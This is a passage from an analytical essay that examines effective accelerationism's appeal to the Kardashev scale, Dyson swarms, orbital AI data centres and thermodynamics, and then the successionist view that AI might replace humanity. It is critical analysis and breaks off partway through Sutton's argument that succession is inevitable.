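- work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface;
- a tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet, and processing and losses take the rest;
- material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit;
- half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of it goes in the last four years.

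A rough calculation shows why it takes so little time. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre delivers 3 × 10⁹ watts after losses, and a tenth of that goes into lifting. Getting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so the array lifts 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 billion kilograms in five years. Half of this becomes collectors at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, which gives about 670 square kilometres. Each five-year cycle therefore multiplies the collecting area by about 670. The finished swarm covers 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, so the number of cycles n is

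n = log(4.2 × 10¹⁶) / log(670) ≈ 5.9

Six cycles take 30 years, close to the published figure, and the collecting area doubles about every six months on average.

Most of the assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the overall result. If each five-year cycle only doubled the collecting area, the swarm would take 55 cycles, or about 276 years. The result does depend on new collectors powering the production of more collectors. If the first array had to lift all the material by itself, at 33 kilograms a second, it would need about 300 trillion years.

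The feedback in turn depends on automation. If every square kilometre of collector needed one human technician, the finished swarm would need five million times Earth's present population. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this by assuming that "any task that can be performed, can be automated", including building new factories. They understate this assumption in the published abstract, where they call it "improved automation".

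They also worry that the planet's core would need cooling as the mining reached it, and that collectors would get harder to place as the orbits filled up. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) adds that only a limited number of orbiting belts can fit around a star without crossing. None of this threatens the basic idea, because a swarm could miss much of the Sun's light and still collect an enormous amount. But the 31 years begin only once a mine on Mercury can run and expand itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-copying machines as technologies that people could plausibly have "over the next few millennia".

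### Launching the probes

The swarm would then power electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and starts the process again. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, by analogy with acorns and bacteria, but also work through a 500-tonne one based on a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Nearly all the rest of the probe is fuel for slowing down at its destination. The launch times in the table are based on the swarm's entire output going into the launch.

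| Rocket used for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title apply to the fusion case. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator, and with Freitas's heavier one the same launch takes thousands of years. Even 11,400 years, though, is short for a civilization that plans to last a million. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable, because small changes to either would greatly increase the energy required.

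They never present any of this as a forecast. They doubt that people would unite behind such a project, and they suggest that because so large a future is possible, humanity may be obliged to protect it from risk.

### What Denain and Ho think the debate leaves out

Whether AI would bring the start of such a project closer depends on how hard its parts are to invent. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, JS Denain and Anson Ho (2026) complain that almost nobody has tried to find out. They wrote the essay for a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, but the views are their own. They criticize the common claim that Dyson swarms and spacecraft travelling near the speed of light will follow within a few years of automated AI research. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects such spacecraft, or molecular nanotechnology, a year or two after a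 vast population of superhuman AIs starts work.

Denain and Ho divide the claim into two parts. They find it quite plausible that AI will improve very fast once it automates AI research, and they see no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it. They are less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is all that has held technology back. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, and people who forecast Dyson spheres rarely work out how hard one would be by comparison. Although the essay's subtitle refers to thinking about what a Dyson sphere would take, Denain and Ho don't list the obstacles or give an estimate of their own.

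They propose that researchers define a technology precisely, state what AI they are assuming (how many AI workers, how fast they are, and what machines they can use to move things), and then estimate the time and resources needed to develop it. They admire "Eternity in six hours" as exploratory engineering, but it makes no explicit assumptions about how capable or abundant AI is. The only public work they know of that states such assumptions is Binder's, on a minimal solar power system whose output could double within weeks in an economy with plenty of robot labour.

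Denain and Ho answer the objection that such estimates never work by citing past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these successes, and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse.

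Tsiolkovsky's case also shows that a feasibility study is a poor guide to dates. His physics was right, but the engineering still took four decades. Better engineers would have shortened that, and AI might shorten it a great deal, but some delay would remain. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six years to reach orbit around Mercury on a fuel-saving route. If the first three prototype mines on Mercury failed, flight times alone could take a decade or more, however clever the designer.

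### AI as a customer for energy

For now, AI contributes to humanity's climb up the Kardashev scale mainly by using electricity. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, a mean of 55 gigawatts, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the power humanity uses. AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also store photographs and stream films. Forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on Earth by 2030, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Running them all at full power would raise humanity's rating on Sagan's formula by about 0.0002.

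AI's use of electricity also doesn't by itself increase the supply. If a data centre outbids an aluminium smelter for the same power, AI uses more, but civilization as a whole uses no more than before. Demand can lead people to build new supply, and this is happening to some extent. Forethought describes waits of several years for grid connections, which have pushed AI companies to generate their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis, and OpenAI and Oracle have ordered large turbines for sites in Texas.

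SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, reports that its AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion.

But a boom in any large industry, such as aluminium, would also increase demand for turbines. The accelerationists' argument requires AI to help build power plants as well as use their electricity, with AI designing better reactors and robots constructing them. American electricity figures don't yet show this happening.

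### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX has proposed a project in which demand for AI would pay for the first step in expanding beyond Earth. Musk isn't one of e/acc's founders, but in 2026 his company cited the Kardashev scale in a regulatory filing. On 30 January SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for authority to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, in order to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI", as Fortune (2026) quoted the filing. SpaceX called the project the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). That notice opened the application to public comment but did not approve it. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines for getting satellites into orbit and the bond that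 operators post.

In its June prospectus, SpaceX defines "Kardashev Type II" in the glossary and describes it as the status an ever-expanding spacefaring civilization would reach. The company argues that demand for AI is outgrowing Earth's electricity supply, and that solar panels can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area in space as on Earth. It expects to begin launching AI satellites as early as 2028. Phillips (2026), in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents*, reports that the company also envisions lunar factories and a petawatt-scale (10¹⁵ watts) constellation, while admitting that the plan relies on technologies that do not yet exist. A petawatt is 50 times the power humanity uses now and would rate about 0.9 on Sagan's formula, but it is less than one part in 300 billion of the Sun's output.

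Critics often say that orbit is a bad place to shed heat. Nandlall (2026), in *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers*, compares an orbital data centre to a thousand chips sealed in a thermos, because a vacuum insulates and heat can leave only as infrared radiation. Forethought thinks engineers can manage this. Radiators of the International Space Station's generation shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and Forethought estimates that light carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360. For a gigawatt of computing, that would cut the mass of the radiators from about 77,000 tonnes to between 3,000 and 6,000. Nobody has flown radiators that perform this well at close to this scale.

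Cost is the more serious doubt about orbital data centres. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs $37.6 billion over five years in a data centre connected to the grid. In orbit it would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, although the two cheaper cases also assume lighter equipment. Each total includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware. Launches now cost around $1,500 per kilogram, so the case for orbit depends on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, becoming reusable many times over. Nobody could replace dead chips in orbit, and Forethought allows for losing about 9 per cent of the computing power each year.

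It concludes that orbital data centres will probably not hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first, but could account for much or even most new capacity during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts in 2031.

Other assessments range from cautious to sceptical. Bain & Company, a consultancy, thinks orbital data centres could begin to scale up in the early 2030s. Another consultancy, BCG, estimates that they would cost two and a half to three times as much as those on the ground today and considers them unlikely ever to compete on cost. A reader of *Will we really put data centers in space?* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Forethought had underestimated the cost of the satellites themselves, which need propulsion, guidance and laser links as well as a frame. SpaceX, which wants to sell shares,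 is the most optimistic, but it lists among its risks that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", Reuters reported.

Accelerationists can still use the plan to argue against a slowdown. If AI companies become the first customers for solar power in space, their spending could pay for rockets and factories that later serve other purposes, and a slowdown would remove those customers. This argument is better than the Kardashev label, but it depends on launch prices lower than anyone has yet achieved.

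### Necessary, or only faster?

The founders call AI necessary for moving up the Kardashev scale, and for a Dyson swarm they are partly right. People could not tend 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres of collectors by hand, so a swarm would need very capable automation, but that does not mean it would need AGI. Freitas's probe needed only basic AI, though it took 500 years to copy itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention programmed biological cells as another possible route to self-copying machinery. The claim is weaker still lower down the scale. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), a blog, considered what it would take for solar panels to spread even across the open ocean. AI and robotics could produce the necessary economic expansion, but so could centuries of ordinary population growth.

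The claim that AI would speed up the climb has much better support. Human labour has always limited growth in physical output, and Binder estimates in his tables how much faster output could grow without that limit. Even if his estimate is several times too high, AI would still bring Sagan's Type I forward by centuries compared with growth of 2 per cent a year. This requires AI that can run factories as well as write software, and owners who choose to build power plants with it. Neither condition holds yet, but both are plausible, and people who want to slow AI down can accept that.

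Some accelerationists go further and treat each year of delay to AI as a year lost from the climb up the Kardashev scale. That would be true if AI were the only bottleneck. If energy output then doubled every year once AGI arrived, and the world's power supply grew by 3 per cent during a one-year pause, the boom would start from a slightly higher base and make up about 16 days, so nearly the whole year would be lost. But if the project is waiting for a reusable rocket or a furnace that works on Mercury, and engineers keep developing those during the pause, the Dyson swarm might be finished no later than before. Choosing between these cases would take the kind of estimate that Denain and Ho say is missing. The claim that a year's pause loses a full year is therefore a guess, and probably an overestimate for any pause that ends on time.

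## Whether thermodynamics favours acceleration

Verdon responds to the charge that the climb up the Kardashev scale is a guess by arguing that the laws of physics favour growth. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and Bayeslord base this claim on thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. They rely in particular on work that Jeremy England published while he was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England derived a real result that other physicists take seriously, but it concerns how much heat certain changes must give off. Verdon and Bayeslord use it to predict which future will come about.

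### Entropy, heat and the direction of time

Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements a system could have while looking the same. A shuffled pack of cards has more entropy than a sorted one because far more orders look shuffled than sorted. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, on average. Hot coffee cools because there are vastly more ways for its energy to spread through the room than to stay in the cup. While the coffee is hot, it contains free energy, and a small engine could run on the temperature difference between the coffee and the room. Once the coffee reaches room temperature, all the energy still exists, but it can no longer do work.

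Order can increase in one place if entropy rises by more somewhere else. A refrigerator, for example, makes ice but warms the kitchen. Physicists call a refrigerator a driven system because an outside source keeps supplying it with energy. A leaf in sunlight is also a driven system, and living things in general maintain their order in the same way, by taking in free energy and giving off heat.

In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published an exact link between heat and the direction of time. If you filmed a large molecule as water molecules knocked it about, then played the film backwards, the laws of motion would allow what you saw. But if the molecule gave off heat in the original, the water in the backward version would have to return that heat at exactly the right moments, which rarely happens. Crooks showed that the probability of a path, divided by the probability of its reversal, equals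 e raised to the power of the heat released, measured in units of kT. One kT is roughly the energy of one molecular knock. A path that releases 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, and one that releases 20 is nearly 500 million times as likely.

### England's inequality

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this relation from single paths to changes that a biologist would recognize, such as one bacterium becoming two. His result is:

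β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ΔS_int + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] ≥ 0

- I and II are the starting and finishing conditions, such as "one healthy bacterium in broth" and "two healthy bacteria in broth". Each covers an enormous number of microscopic arrangements.
- ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat that the system releases into its surroundings on the way from I to II.
- β is one divided by the temperature in energy units, so β⟨ΔQ⟩ is the entropy that this heat adds to the surroundings.
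- ΔS_int is the change in entropy inside the system, which here includes the broth.
- π(I→II) is the probability that a system prepared in I will be in II after a set time.
- π(II→I) is the probability that, after the same length of time again, it will be back in I.

The first two terms add up to the total entropy that the change produces. The third, a natural logarithm, is negative whenever the change is more likely to happen than to reverse, so the sum of the first two must be large enough to offset it. A change that is a million times more likely to happen than to reverse must produce at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of entropy. If I and II cover all the same arrangements, the logarithm is zero and the inequality reduces to the ordinary second law.

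England applied this to *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that divides every 20 minutes in warm broth. He needed the probability that a new bacterium turns back into the food it was made from. Because nobody has ever seen that happen, he instead estimated the probability of an event he considered likelier, in which water breaks all 1.6 billion of the cell's peptide bonds (the links in its proteins) by chance. A single bond lasts about 600 years. From this he calculated that irreversibility alone requires at least 6.7 × 10¹⁰ units of entropy per division, or 42 per bond. Assembling the cell's parts in the right order adds at most about 10 per bond. The bacterium actually gives off 220 units of heat per bond, less than six times the minimum of 42. Per division, it gives off about 1.5 billionths of a joule, against a minimum of 0.3 billionths.

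An earlier draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), had put the minimum at 75 per bond, so the figure depends a good deal on how one models a cell falling apart. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* presented the published result as showing that *E. coli* copies itself almost as efficiently as possible. England added that, as far as thermodynamics goes, the bacterium might grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. He expected the real limit to come from the speed of its chemical reactions.

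### Why the inequality cannot rank futures

The founders write in the *Notes* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. Crooks's relation contains an exponential, but it compares a change with its reversal. Determining which of two futures is more likely requires comparing their forward probabilities, and England's inequality contains only the ratio of a forward probability to a backward one.

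Suppose a system can end up in state A or state B. It reaches A with probability 0.9 and would return with probability 0.09, a ratio of 10, so the change must produce at least 2.3 units of entropy. It reaches B with a probability of one in a million and would return with a probability of one in a trillion, a ratio of a million, so that change must produce at least 13.8 units. The minimum for B is six times the minimum for A, but the system is 900,000 times less likely to end up in B.

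England did find one link between heat and growth. He considered a simple replicator that copies itself at a rate g and reverts to its ingredients at a rate δ, and showed that making each copy must produce at least ln(g/δ) units of entropy. Of two equally durable replicators, the one that dissipates more heat can therefore have a higher maximum growth rate. This is the closest result in the paper to the founders' claim, but it concerns only the maximum rate, and England noted that a replicator can also raise that maximum by being simpler or wearing out sooner.

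He illustrated this with RNA and DNA. One strand of RNA can copy itself in about an hour and takes about four years to break down in water. Each copy must therefore release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction can supply. Anyone who took this as advice for civilizations would have to recommend fragile ones as readily as energetic ones.

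Later work has not overturned the general inequality. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's relation differently and describes the ideas behind it as serious physics. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, also accepts it, but argues that England was wrong to apply it to growth and death. England had assumed that replicators die by turning back into their exact ingredients, at a constant rate per individual. Kolchinsky proved that nothing can both die this way and copy itself at a constant rate per individual. If replicators mostly disappeared by falling apart into their ingredients, new ones would mostly assemble spontaneously from those ingredients, without a parent, which would not be self-replication.

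When real bacteria die, they break down into waste. This is a separate process from growth, and no general law of thermodynamics connects the two rates. Kolchinsky put the death rate of *E. coli*, about five in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula and got a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy. The cell produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ units, more than 40 billion times as much. One molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, releases about 20 units. The formula's minimum is therefore too low to explain anything about how a bacterium lives.

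### Dissipative adaptation

England's later hypothesis of dissipative adaptation is more ambitious because it concerns the structures that matter settles into when an outside source drives it with energy. A cluster of particles needs energy to change shape, and the outside source can supply it. If the cluster then releases that energy as heat, it cannot easily change back. Over time, it should accumulate changes made while absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy.

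Popular accounts soon made this claim stronger. In the Physics Forums discussion *A new thermodynamic theory of life*, Pythagorean quoted a 2014 article claiming that driven matter "will often gradually restructure itself in order to dissipate increasingly more energy". The *Notes* present what the article said happens "often" as a law of the universe.

England's own claim is more guarded. In a 2015 article, he gave a formula comparing two possible outcomes of the same driven process. Their relative odds depend on the energy of each outcome, how easily the system can reach it, how much work the system absorbs along the way, and how much that work varies from run to run. More dissipation makes an outcome more likely if the other factors are equal, but they rarely are.

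Simulations gave the hypothesis some support. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England modelled a soup of 25 chemicals that reacted in a random network. Outside energy sources could drive some of the reactions hard, but only at rare combinations of concentrations. More often than chance would explain, the soup settled at finely tuned concentrations that put the driving at an extreme of its available range. In the same year Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that reacted while a rhythmic force shook them. Structures formed that resonated with the force and absorbed more energy from it, which helped stabilize them.

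These results suggest that simple matter can adapt to an energy source without natural selection. But both results came from toy models whose designers chose the rules, including where strong driving was available, and nothing in the models reproduced or thought. In *Design of conditions for self-replication*, Sarkar and England studied the conditions under which copying can happen at all. In 2021 England and other colleagues proposed a different rule and tested it on small flapping robots. They found that driven systems spend most of their time in arrangements where the driving jostles them least. Such an arrangement might absorb a great deal of energy or very little, depending on the system.

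### The principle of maximum entropy production

The principle of maximum entropy production would support the founders' argument better, if it were true. According to it, a system far from equilibrium takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest. Rod Swenson proposed it in 1989 as a general law of evolution. Its supporters can point to Garth Paltridge, who in the 1970s calculated roughly the right pattern of temperatures on Earth by assuming that the atmosphere maximizes its entropy production.

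Critics reply that the principle fails in simpler cases. In the 1940s Ilya Prigogine showed that a system close to equilibrium and under fixed constraints settles into the state in which it produces the least entropy. In 2012 the chemist John Ross and two colleagues used well-understood chemical reactions to argue that thermodynamic constraints do not determine how fast reactions run, and that predictions from such principles have no scientific foundation. Defenders say the counterexamples fall outside the principle's scope.

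Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, call the field "heavily debated" and offer an experiment in support of the principle. They suspended silver particles in alcohol and applied a voltage, and the particles lined up into chains that carried current. They then wired two such vials in parallel, behind a 500,000-ohm resistor that limited the total current. In 14 of the 15 runs listed, only one vial had a working chain at the end. Once one chain conducted well, the voltage across both vials collapsed, leaving too little to build a chain in the other. The final current averaged 97.6 per cent of the maximum the circuit allowed. Since the heat released is proportional to the current, entropy production was also close to its maximum.

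The competition between the vials is a neat result, but the 97.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the resistor set the maximum and any good conductor would come close to it. Copper wire would have come closer than the chains did. Going by the published figures, a typical winning chain had a resistance of about 12,000 ohms. With a resistor of that size in place of the 500,000-ohm one, the same chain would have reached only half the maximum. Heavier particles formed no chains when the voltage was too low, and the researchers suggest that the principle may hold only where the driving is strong enough.

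They also point out that testing it can be circular, because one can call any observed rate of entropy production the maximum that the constraints allowed. They avoided this by using a circuit whose maximum they could calculate beforehand, but nobody can do that for a civilization. Han and colleagues say that a civilization's constraints are not fixed, because life can spread to other planets and stars.

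They nevertheless conclude that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural". Their graph fits a curve with growth of about 1.5 per cent a year to about two centuries of human energy use, then extends it. On that curve, humanity would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth (Type I) by about 2600, the Sun's whole output (Type II) by about 4100 and the galaxy's (Type III) by about 5600. The entropy principle plays no part in this calculation. The dates also conflict with the paper's text, which puts Type I 200 to 500 years away and Type II 3,000 to 10,000 years after that. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no civilization could expand from one star to the whole galaxy in 1,500 years. The researchers acknowledge that the curve ignores relativity.

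Han and colleagues' forecast applies only to a civilization that survives an "entropy bottleneck", which they place at about humanity's present level of energy use. People who want to slow AI down worry about whether humanity will survive this stage. Han and colleagues also expect a Dyson sphere to cut off sunlight and endanger other life on Earth. They make no case for speeding up AI, and an accelerationist who cites their forecast of a rise up the Kardashev scale should also cite these risks.

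Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, use similar language but reach a different policy. They count growth among the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and say that halting it would contradict the nature of life. They base this on the idea that open systems evolve to maximize energy flow, which is close to the disputed principle, and add no experiment or derivation of their own. They are concerned about the heat that AI will release on Earth. They write the planet's total as today's human heat output, minus the heat AI saves by making the economy more efficient, plus the heat AI gives off.

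They then compare four paths: doing without AI, keeping AI's savings to cool the planet, reinvesting those savings so that total heat stays near today's level, and growing to the planet's limit. They call the last path accelerationist and judge it "systemically fragile", because a civilization running at its limit has no margin for a solar storm or an unexpected change in the climate. They recommend that total heat never exceed today's level, which would hold humanity at about K = 0.73 until industry moved off the planet. They are right that a safety margin is worth having, though their curves are illustrations, not estimates. But recommending a limit makes sense only if people can choose to limit growth, which they couldn't do if growth were an imperative like gravity.

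### From heat to capitalism and AI

Even if matter did tend to dissipate as much energy as it could, the founders would need several more steps to justify a policy on AI. Their argument in the *Notes* moves through evolution, intelligence and capitalism, and each step relies on a premise that does not follow from thermodynamics.

| Step in the argument | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
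| Evolution favours whatever uses free energy fastest | Using more energy leads to more surviving offspring |
| Evolution produces ever more intelligence | Intelligence repays what it costs to run |
| Capitalism directs energy towards civilization's growth | The most profitable firms are those that help civilization capture energy |
| AI continues the process | AI serves the civilization that built it, or its own growth is what matters |
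| People should speed the process up | The result is good |

The first two conditions hold in some environments and fail in others. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, which use a lot of energy, because offspring that use less energy do better there. Bacteria have thrived for more than three billion years without brains. Evolution produced human intelligence, but only once as far as anyone knows, and a single case is weak evidence for a law.

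Capitalism doesn't reliably increase energy use either. Manufacturers have made a lot of money from LED bulbs, which sell because they use less electricity. US electricity generation hardly grew from 2008 to 2023, while the economy expanded by about a third. A firm survives by making a profit, which it can do by using energy, saving it, or sometimes leaving other people to pay for its pollution. The founders could answer that efficiency frees energy for other uses, as it has over two centuries, but the evidence for that comes from economic history rather than thermodynamics.

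The fourth condition concerns whether machines could be civilization's heirs. As part of the same step, the founders predict that unconscious minds will lose out, but they offer no calculation to support this.

Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a process happens. It overwhelmingly favours the reaction between petrol and oxygen, yet a can of petrol may sit in a garage for years without burning. A match starts the reaction without making it any more favourable. Under England's formula, a replicator that makes 100 copies for every one that decays has the same minimum entropy production per copy whether it does this in an hour or a century. England noted that thermodynamics limits only the ratio of the copying rate to the decay rate. Similarly, a civilization that took 3,000 years to reach Type II would obey the second law as well as one that took 300.

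### Fisher's theorem and regulation

The founders' argument against regulation appeals to genetics. Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930, and in the *Notes* Verdon and Bayeslord paraphrase it as a link between variety and the speed of adaptation. In a simple case they are right. Suppose that half of a population leave 1.1 offspring each, the other half leave 0.9, and offspring take after their parents. Average fitness is 1. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 55 per cent of the population, and average fitness rises to

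0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01

The rise of 0.01 equals the variance in fitness, 0.1². If the two types had left 1.3 and 0.7 offspring, the variance and the rise would both have been 0.09.

Fisher's theorem is narrower than the paraphrase. It counts only variation that offspring reliably inherit, and only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes directly. Other factors, such as a worsening environment or stronger rivals, can lower average fitness at the same time, and Fisher expected that they usually would. Fitness also means only the number of descendants, so something harmful, such as an email scam that spreads from one inbox to a million, can be extremely fit.

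More variety is not always an improvement, either. Radiation increases a population's genetic variety, but most of the new mutations that affect fitness are harmful. Selection turns variety into progress by removing the failures, which works only if the rest of the population survives them. When a bad restaurant closes, its customers eat elsewhere and other owners learn from its mistakes. People who want to slow AI fear an experiment that kills everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Fisher's theorem cannot show whether they are right, because it assumes that the population survives. The founders' case for free experiment is good for most software, and it does not depend on genetics.

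In a side note to the *Notes*, Verdon and Bayeslord welcome the idea of an archipelago of "network states" that would try out different systems of government and compete for members and money. By that reasoning, a country that tries pausing AI adds to the world's variety of rules. A worldwide pause would reduce that variety, as would a worldwide agreement never to regulate AI.

### The "will of the universe"

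Even if physics did favour a civilization that captures more and more energy, the founders' conclusion that people should follow this "will of the universe" would need another premise, that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards. No experiment could establish that premise, and few people believe it once they see it written down. In the eighteenth century David Hume complained that writers on morality move in this way from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step.

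A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the point with a story. A doctor tells you that he could treat your mother's cancer but won't, because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. The commenter could have added that, by the founders' description of what nature favours, the tumour has a better claim than the patient, because it takes in energy and copies its cells faster than the tissue around it.

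An accelerationist can reply that the tumour soon kills its host and dies too, while a living patient belongs to a civilization that could spread life to other stars. But doctors also rightly treat patients whose survival will make no difference to the settlement of space. A better reply is that the founders think life and intelligence are worth expanding and look to physics for how to do it. They never meant that whatever happens is good. Many people who have never heard of Crooks would agree with them about life. But the founders bring this value to the physics, and they could hold it even if dissipative adaptation were false.

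The *Notes* describe dissipative adaptation as matter capturing free energy and converting it to entropy, but they describe the will of the universe as civilizations capturing free energy and converting it to "utility". A physicist can measure entropy, but utility depends on what somebody wants. If entropy were the aim, a thick cloud of dust around a star would do nearly as well as a Dyson swarm, because it too absorbs starlight and re-emits it as low-temperature heat. Nick Bostrom considers stars burning unused a waste, so even people who agree about the entropy can disagree about whether to welcome it.

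The founders also reply that an adaptive system will eventually outperform a static one, and that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". Whoever resists will therefore lose to someone who doesn't, which gives even people who dislike the trend a reason to keep up with it. But a slowdown in AI would not make a society static, since medicine, energy and most software could go on changing during a pause on the largest models. Competitors can also agree on limits. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no country overtook the rest by continuing to make them. Whether rivals could keep a similar agreement on AI depends on politics and verification. Even a correct prediction about who will win doesn't show that the winner deserves help.

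### Inevitable or not

The founders say that e/acc means having faith in a process of adaptation, and also that its members should help speed it up. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if physics guarantees that civilization will accelerate, a pause cannot stop it and there is no need to argue against one. If people can stop it, as Verdon accepts whenever he warns of a "hard cutoff" in which AI never arrives, then physics does not guarantee acceleration and the founders need some other reason for preferring it.

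Marxists faced the same objection in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Rudolf Stammler asked why anyone would form a party to bring about an inevitable revolution, when nobody forms one to bring about an eclipse of the Moon. Georgi Plekhanov answered that human action is one of the causes of a revolution but plays no part in an eclipse. An accelerationist can likewise say that essays and start-ups are among the causes of a larger civilization, which removes the contradiction. But campaigns for a pause obey the same physical laws. If the outcome depends on which side is more persuasive, the two sides have to argue about which outcome is better, and both can appeal to the laws of physics equally well.

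Accelerationists do better without the guarantee or the cosmic will. They can start from the widely shared value that conscious life is precious and should continue, and use physics only to work out what that requires. Life persists by consuming free energy, and any one source eventually runs out, so a civilization that never looks for new sources will die. Verdon and Bayeslord come close to this argument in the *Notes* when they write that maintaining life means acquiring energy from beyond the solar system. Unlike the appeal to the "will of the universe", this argument is valid and its physics is sound.

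Life's need for energy is weak support for acceleration, because staying alive takes only a steady supply, while growth requires a rising one. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 8,500 times as much power as humanity uses, and the planet should remain habitable for about another billion years. Life will eventually have to leave Earth to outlast the Sun, but a civilization that started a few decades later would still have time to do so.

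## Machine successors and the loss of humanity

The life that eventually leaves Earth may not be human, and some accelerationists would not mind. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, at least if the successors have certain qualities. For people who hold this view, the main reason for slowing AI, that a mistake could kill everyone, is weaker. A successionist can accept that human extinction is likely and still want to press ahead, because they believe an AI that outlived humanity and settled the galaxy would preserve what matters.

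Elon Musk has moved towards this way of thinking. In an August 2014 tweet, quoted at the start of Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man* in Arena Magazine, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of his old warning and said he still had concerns about AI safety. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. Musk did not say whether any people would be left. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026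 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critic's summary of an interview earlier that year by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, had already concluded that Musk would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

The idea that what matters could outlive humanity predates effective accelerationism. In 2002, Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that could cover machines.

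### Four views of what should follow humanity

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes two groups of people who expect machines to inherit the future. The first wants humans to become machines through enhancement and uploading. The second would let newly built machines displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres opposes both and thinks the word "successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley hold the first, milder view.

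On that milder view, humans and machines will merge or live side by side. Torres says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with it. Torres doubts that unmodified humans would last long in such a world, because superior beings would find them useless and in the way. This assumes that those beings would care only about usefulness. People look after elderly relatives and pay for nature reserves, but they have also destroyed many habitats, so anyone who counts on coexistence needs a reason to expect the kinder treatment.

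Others regard AIs as humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Moravec thought humanity should give these "mind children" every advantage and bow out once it had nothing left to contribute.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and error), gave Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, a four-step argument in 2025 that succession is inevitable:

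1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

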